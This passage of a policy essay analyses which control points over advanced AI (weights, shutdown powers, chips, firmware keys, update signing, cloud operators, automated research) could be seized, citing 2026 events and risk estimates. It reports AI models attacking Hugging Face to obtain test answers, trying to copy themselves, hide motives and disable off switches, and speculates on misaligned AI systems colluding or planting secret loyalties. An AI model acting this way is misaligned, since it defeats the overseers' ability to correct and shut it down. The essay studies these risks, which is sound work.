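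Security against theft is also hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but it would be a more attractive target. In the earlier example of a key with a single holder, an attempt on something valued at 1,000 stopped being worthwhile when the chance of success fell below 5.7%. If a merger tripled the value, the chance would have to fall below 2% to deter an attempt.

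Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No outside developer would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty, and the merged project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems. Its leaders would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less able to restrain the other.

Suppose there are five equally advanced developers, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each. A foreign thief who wants one advanced model needs to capture only one developer, and has a 41% chance of success. A captor who wants AI that nobody can match must capture all five, and has a 0.001% chance. Having several developers therefore raises the thief's chances and lowers the captor's, which helps to explain the disagreement. The 0.001% figure holds only while the five stay level, because if one pulls far ahead, capturing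 that one is enough.

Critics of having several projects add that each one might build an AI that escapes human control. If each project had an independent 5% chance of doing so, five projects would have a 23% chance of at least one escape. This probably overstates the added risk, since developers learn from one another's mistakes and one large project might build many risky systems. Critics also expect more projects to mean more spies and leaks. Defenders of several projects reply that the government could secure a handful of them, and that a merged project might employ just as many people. Cotra accepts that keeping several companies level would leave each with less time for safety, and doubts that anyone could keep them precisely level.

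Forethought is very unsure whether merging would do more harm than good, but tentatively guesses that it would. That guess seems reasonable if the threat is a company leader trying to seize power, because rival companies can expose the attempt. Several companies in one country are a weaker check on a head of government, who can give orders to all of them.

As a compromise, one project could train the basic model and many companies could adapt it and sell access. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, but the central project could plant a secret loyalty in the shared model. Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a project could abandon such arrangements once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

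Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours a single project, shared among countries, with a monopoly on AGI. The project would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Countries outside the project would benefit too, so they would have less reason to steal the weights or start a race. But the monopoly would make the project extremely valuable to seize, and the host country would be best placed to seize it. The other members could restrain the host only if they held some of the chips and enough shares of the key to stop the host from running the model alone.

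## Control points that stay dangerous

Some control points remain worth seizing because they are hard to divide or because they were created as safeguards. Both are true of the power to stop an AI system. In June 2026, American companies saw how quickly a government could use that power.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone.

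The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A group of government-approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 about a week before the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The motive is unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the order to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals). It calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and notes that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank generally hostile to the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate. Outsiders could not tell whether it was, and they would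 have the same difficulty if someone who had seized this control point gave a similar order for worse reasons.

The legal basis was also doubtful, yet customers lost access at once. Export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but a customer with an account has only potential access to answers that the model has not yet written. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the department's own export bureau had said potential access is not release. A rule covering model weights might have given the department a stronger legal basis, but the administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

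### Early access for the government

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the order's central section, which requires the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. Developers would then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release.

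The order calls this voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the order invokes none.

In practice, developers had reason to cooperate. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic made four commitments to the government when its models returned, and GovConWire lists expanded pre-release access among them. The government's power to stop a model had helped it get early access to future ones.

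The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions*, by Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, lists what remained unclear in October: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

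Someone who controlled this process could decide who gets a new model first. In Conner's hypothetical examples, a president names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or holds back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. Such favouritism would be hard to expose under secret rules.

A thirty-day lead is short now, but it would matter far more if AI greatly sped up research, provided the government had enough chips and used the model for research.

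Publishing the trigger for review would help outsiders check that officials apply it evenly. But developers could evade a simple computing threshold as easily here as in the approval of training runs. Tech Policy Press therefore recommends using computing only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do and checks for later changes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The same week, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. Lieu had already drafted the bill. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

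The table summarises the sponsor's draft of 13 July of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who must have a switch? | Companies that offer others an AI system built with over $100 million of computing, and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| What must it do? | Stop the system from running, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down |
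| Who can order its use? | The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Whom must the secretary consult? | The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| How can the company appeal? | It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and silence for five days counts as a refusal |
| Can a court review the order? | Yes, if the company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
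| What is the penalty for disobeying? | Up to $20 million a day |

The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One example is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Others are interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding abilities from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. A jailbreak report alone would probably not qualify, so the bar for acting would be higher than the one applied to Anthropic in June. But the bill would leave export controls available for the same purpose.

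The draft gives the decision to one person, the secretary, who must consult two colleagues but does not need their consent. The president can dismiss all three. An order has no expiry date, and appealing to the secretary does not suspend it. There is no deadline for the court or for the report that Congress receives on each order. The public cannot use freedom of information laws to get the company's confidential submissions.

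The draft's definition of lost control could undermine law-following AI, because its examples include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its operator in a high-stakes setting. If a president told a system to help with a coup and it refused, the secretary might be able to treat the refusal as an incident and order the company to shut the system down. An exception for refusing illegal instructions would fix this.

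The draft also covers only systems that a company makes available to others, so it would not require a switch for a model that an executive kept for use only inside the company.

The bill is H.R. 9917, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It is a proposal, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if Congress did not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### A stop that is quick to use and hard to keep

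Having no way to shut down an AI system can be worse than misusing a shutdown mechanism, because some harms grow. If an AI system copies itself onto hacked computers and the number of copies doubles every six hours, one copy becomes 256 in two days. A wrongful shutdown usually does about the same damage each day, although it could be catastrophic if a hospital or an army depended on the system.

An off switch may also fail. Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. Turning off the developer's servers would not stop copies running elsewhere. This is a reason to stop a system early, before anyone is sure it is dangerous.

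A government could act quickly but with restraint if short stops were easy to order and long ones were difficult. Suppose five bodies shared the power to order a stop: a federal agency, two state attorneys general, an independent testing laboratory and a judge on call. Any one of them could pause a model for two days, but a longer stop would need the agreement of three. Each body could use the short pause on the same model only once in a year. The developer would still be able to turn the model off itself.

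Consider a captor who wants the model off for a year and has an independent 10% chance of capturing each holder. If a single official has unlimited power, the captor can expect 0.10 × 365 = 36.5 days of shutdown. Under the split version, the captor can expect about four days, mostly from the 0.9% chance of capturing three holders. An honest stop would also be easier to order under the split version, because at least one of the five holders would almost always be available.

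The pause should apply equally to the government and the developer's own staff. Otherwise, someone who seized control of it could cut off everyone else's access to a model while keeping their own. During a pause, essential services could switch to an earlier version of the model. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider this option.

A president would directly control only one of these five holders, but could still use export controls or another emergency law. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Without such a law, a president would have no reason to use the slower route.

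### Chips and the machines that make them

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

A captor who seized TSMC's factories could not switch off the chips that others already owned, so the payoff would arrive slowly. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year and the captor kept every new chip, the captor would own half of the stock after one year and three-quarters after two. Others would need several years to build comparable factories, but they could restrict supplies to the captor's factories in the meantime.

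This restriction would probably work. TSMC needs ASML's engineers and spare parts, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and American design software. Each of these suppliers can halt production, so the industry works somewhat like an n-of-n scheme, which is hard to take over and use but easy to block. If a captor had an independent 3% chance of halting each of seven essential suppliers, the chance of halting at least one would be 19%.

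A second supplier at each stage would make blocking harder. Governments have spent tens of billions of dollars on new chip factories, and some of these factories already operate outside Taiwan. A second manufacturer of machines like ASML's would be much harder to create, since ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop theirs.

Legal control over advanced chips is more concentrated than their production. The United States can restrict chips made abroad with American technology, as it did with Huawei's in 2020. The Commerce Department, which forced Fable offline, administers those rules and so also influences who can buy advanced chips. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. As more people get the weights, control over the chips that run them becomes more valuable, both to regulators and to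 anyone who seizes it.

### Firmware and licence keys

Someone who stole a chipmaker's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that copies model weights from memory or falsely attests that an enclave is secure. The thief would still need to get the firmware onto other people's chips, for example by bribing a data centre's staff or corrupting an update.

Operators who noticed fake firmware signed with a stolen key could reinstall genuine firmware within days, but replacing the key may take years. In 2023, thieves published firmware-signing keys stolen from the computer maker MSI. In some of the affected computers, the means of checking those keys was permanently fixed in the hardware, so owners could not simply switch to a new key. A chipmaker can reduce this danger by building in several keys and a way to cancel each one.

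The chipmaker could also require two signatures, its own and an outside laboratory's. This would stop a thief who had only the chipmaker's key. But the chipmaker designs the circuit that checks the signatures, and a corrupt designer could make it accept a single signature.

Expiring chip licences would give whoever controls renewals a new power to shut chips down. Most chips in use today need no regular permission to run, so nobody can idle them all by withholding it. If every licence lasted 90 days and the expiry dates were spread evenly, someone who seized that control and refused renewals would idle about 1.1% of the chips each day and a third of them after 30 days, which would give owners some time to respond. If all the licences expired together, they could stop every chip at once.

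Chips could accept licences signed by any three of five bodies in different countries, so that no single country could grant or withhold one. A chip with an expired licence could also keep running finished models but be blocked from joining a large training run, so that withholding renewals would not shut down hospitals. The chip would need a reliable way to distinguish running a model from training one, and whoever seized the control point could exploit any error in that method.

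### Signed software updates

The key that signs software updates is a faster way into many machines. In 2019, Russian spies broke into the systems that the American company SolarWinds used to build its network software. The next year, they inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it, so the signature was genuine. Roughly 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies then broke into nine US federal agencies. A security company discovered the intrusion months later.

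Even a quick response may come too late. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some organisations took days to recover. A captor who sent a harmful update to an army's robots would need much less than 78 minutes if the update also made them reject any correction.

Splitting the signing key would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because every signer would have seen the same corrupted program. A better method is for several organisations to build the program separately from the same source code. If the results are identical, each organisation signs the update, and machines install it only when it has enough signatures. An intruder would then have to corrupt several build systems, or hide the malicious code in source that reviewers had approved.

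Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage further. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Hidden code could still escape notice by staying inactive at first, as the SolarWinds code did for up to two weeks. Delay is also risky when an update fixes a security flaw, since attackers can study the fix while most users wait for it. Urgent fixes could go out faster if they changed only a small part of the program, but even those should need several signatures for a robot army.

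### Cloud operators

Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about 60% of the world's spending on rented computing. Someone who controlled one of them could cut off customers, give the chips those customers were using to a favoured developer, or try to copy any model weights not held in a secure enclave.

A supplier can cut off a customer quickly. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned refiner in India, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. A refiner can switch to another email provider fairly soon, but an AI developer that loses 100,000 chips may find no replacements to rent.

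Suppose three equal operators each use 90% of their chips, and someone seizes one operator and shuts it down. The other two have spare capacity for only 22% of the displaced work. To absorb all of it, each operator would have to keep a third of its chips idle. For an operator with 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, that would be about $1 billion of idle hardware.

Developers can make this cheaper by deciding in advance which work to drop. Serving hospitals and emergency services might take only a small part of the capacity, and training runs could wait. Developers would also need encrypted copies of their weights at the other operators and software that runs on those operators' chips.

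Using several operators limits what a corrupt executive at one of them can do. It offers less protection from the US government, because all three companies are American. A foreign operator would be safer from that government, but its own government could seize it, and it may not have enough advanced chips.

### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research may be the most valuable control point, because a captor could use them to gain a growing lead in everything else. These systems could also plant secret loyalties in later models. If a company's AI did the work of 100,000 researchers, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of its computing power would have the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, without the risk that human staff would resign or talk to a journalist.

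Others would have little time to respond. If research moved ten times faster than before, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen between the meetings of a board that met every three months. An auditor or regulator would need continuous access to the company's records and the authority to pause a project without waiting for the next meeting.

Forethought recommends that AI research systems refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security, and it recommends auditing models, their training data and the code that trains them. The refusals would restore some of the protection that human researchers provide when they refuse. But an executive with access to a version without them could use that instead, so the company would have to control such versions as strictly as the weights of its strongest model.

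Each data centre could meter its computing and report the total to an outside auditor, and each research team could report its own use. A gap between the data centres' total and the teams' total would reveal a hidden project. To catch someone diverting 1% of the computing, the auditor would need totals that normally agree to within less than 1%. Even then, someone who had seized the control point could hide the work inside an approved project.

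The other remedy is to keep several developers at a similar level, so that seizing one does not give a decisive lead. This protects much better against people trying to seize control than against flaws the AI systems share. Cotra warns that developers may train their systems in broadly similar ways and make the same mistakes. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both had goals their makers did not intend, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

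### The odds for governments and companies

These dangers are hard to compare, but *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (Forethought's newsletter, 26 November 2026), puts numbers on who might succeed. It estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

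Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. According to nonplus, this figure is lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

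The figures are personal judgements that combine direct guesses with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Small changes in those inputs can change the result a lot. For example, if a hypothetical route has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, they multiply to 6%. Lowering each chance by ten percentage points gives 2.4%, and raising each by ten points gives 12%. Partly for this reason, nonplus gives wide ranges, and the ranking of the routes seems more useful than the exact percentages.

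The 23% also applies only if both assumptions are true. Someone who gave that a 60% chance would get about 14% from those cases, and would have to add the risk from cases where at least one assumption is false.

If the routes do not overlap, about 15 of the 23 percentage points of risk lie outside the company-only routes. Safeguards that bind companies but not governments could therefore remove at most about a third of the estimated risk, and some might increase the total. Suppose a licensing law cut the company-only risk from 8% to 4%, but gave heads of government so much control over AI that the remaining risk rose from 15% to 20%. The total would then rise from 23% to 24%.

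Weakening the government has the opposite problem, because government power is the main reason the company figure is low. A stop that needs several signatures seems better than no stop, because it keeps a way to restrain a company without giving one official the power to stop any company.

An alliance between a head of government and a company is harder to prevent. Normally each could expose or obstruct the other, but as partners they might control the model, the chips and the police. Only outsiders such as courts, state governments, rival developers and foreign suppliers could then resist, and they would need powers and access to AI that neither partner could take away.

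Domestic safeguards do little to stop a foreign autocracy from using AI to seize power, and could make that more likely if they slowed the democracies down. Safeguards that cause little delay are therefore preferable, such as logging, separate keys and slow approval for rare decisions. The foreign threat is not a strong reason to drop safeguards altogether, because a head of government could use it to justify removing every check.

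The table compares the main control points, including those that governments and companies already know how to divide fairly well.

| Control point | Payoff of seizure | Best available split | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy that nobody can recall | Key shares held by staff, outsiders and several governments | Running copies remain exposed |
| Training process | A secret loyalty in later models | Separate teams and several signatures | Approvers may miss poisoned data |
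| Command over armed robots | Force without soldiers who can refuse | Outside approval for domestic use | Plotters can fake the facts that robots check |
| Power to stop | Disabling rivals, or bargaining for access | One signature for two days, three for longer | Other laws may offer a way around |
| Chip production | A growing share of the world's computing | Second suppliers in several countries | Some suppliers would take many years to replace |
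| Firmware and licence keys | Stolen weights, or idle chips | Signatures from the chipmaker and outside bodies | The chipmaker designs the circuit that checks them |
| Update signing | Control of every machine that installs the update | Separate builds and staged release | Reviewers may miss dormant code |
| Cloud operators | Rivals' computing, and perhaps their weights | Several operators with spare capacity | The largest are all under one government |
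| Automated AI research | A lead that grows every month | Several level developers, with outside meters | Others may respond too late |
| Head of government's office | Legal authority over many of the other points | Courts, legislatures, states and allies with their own powers | The holder may ignore, replace or coerce them |
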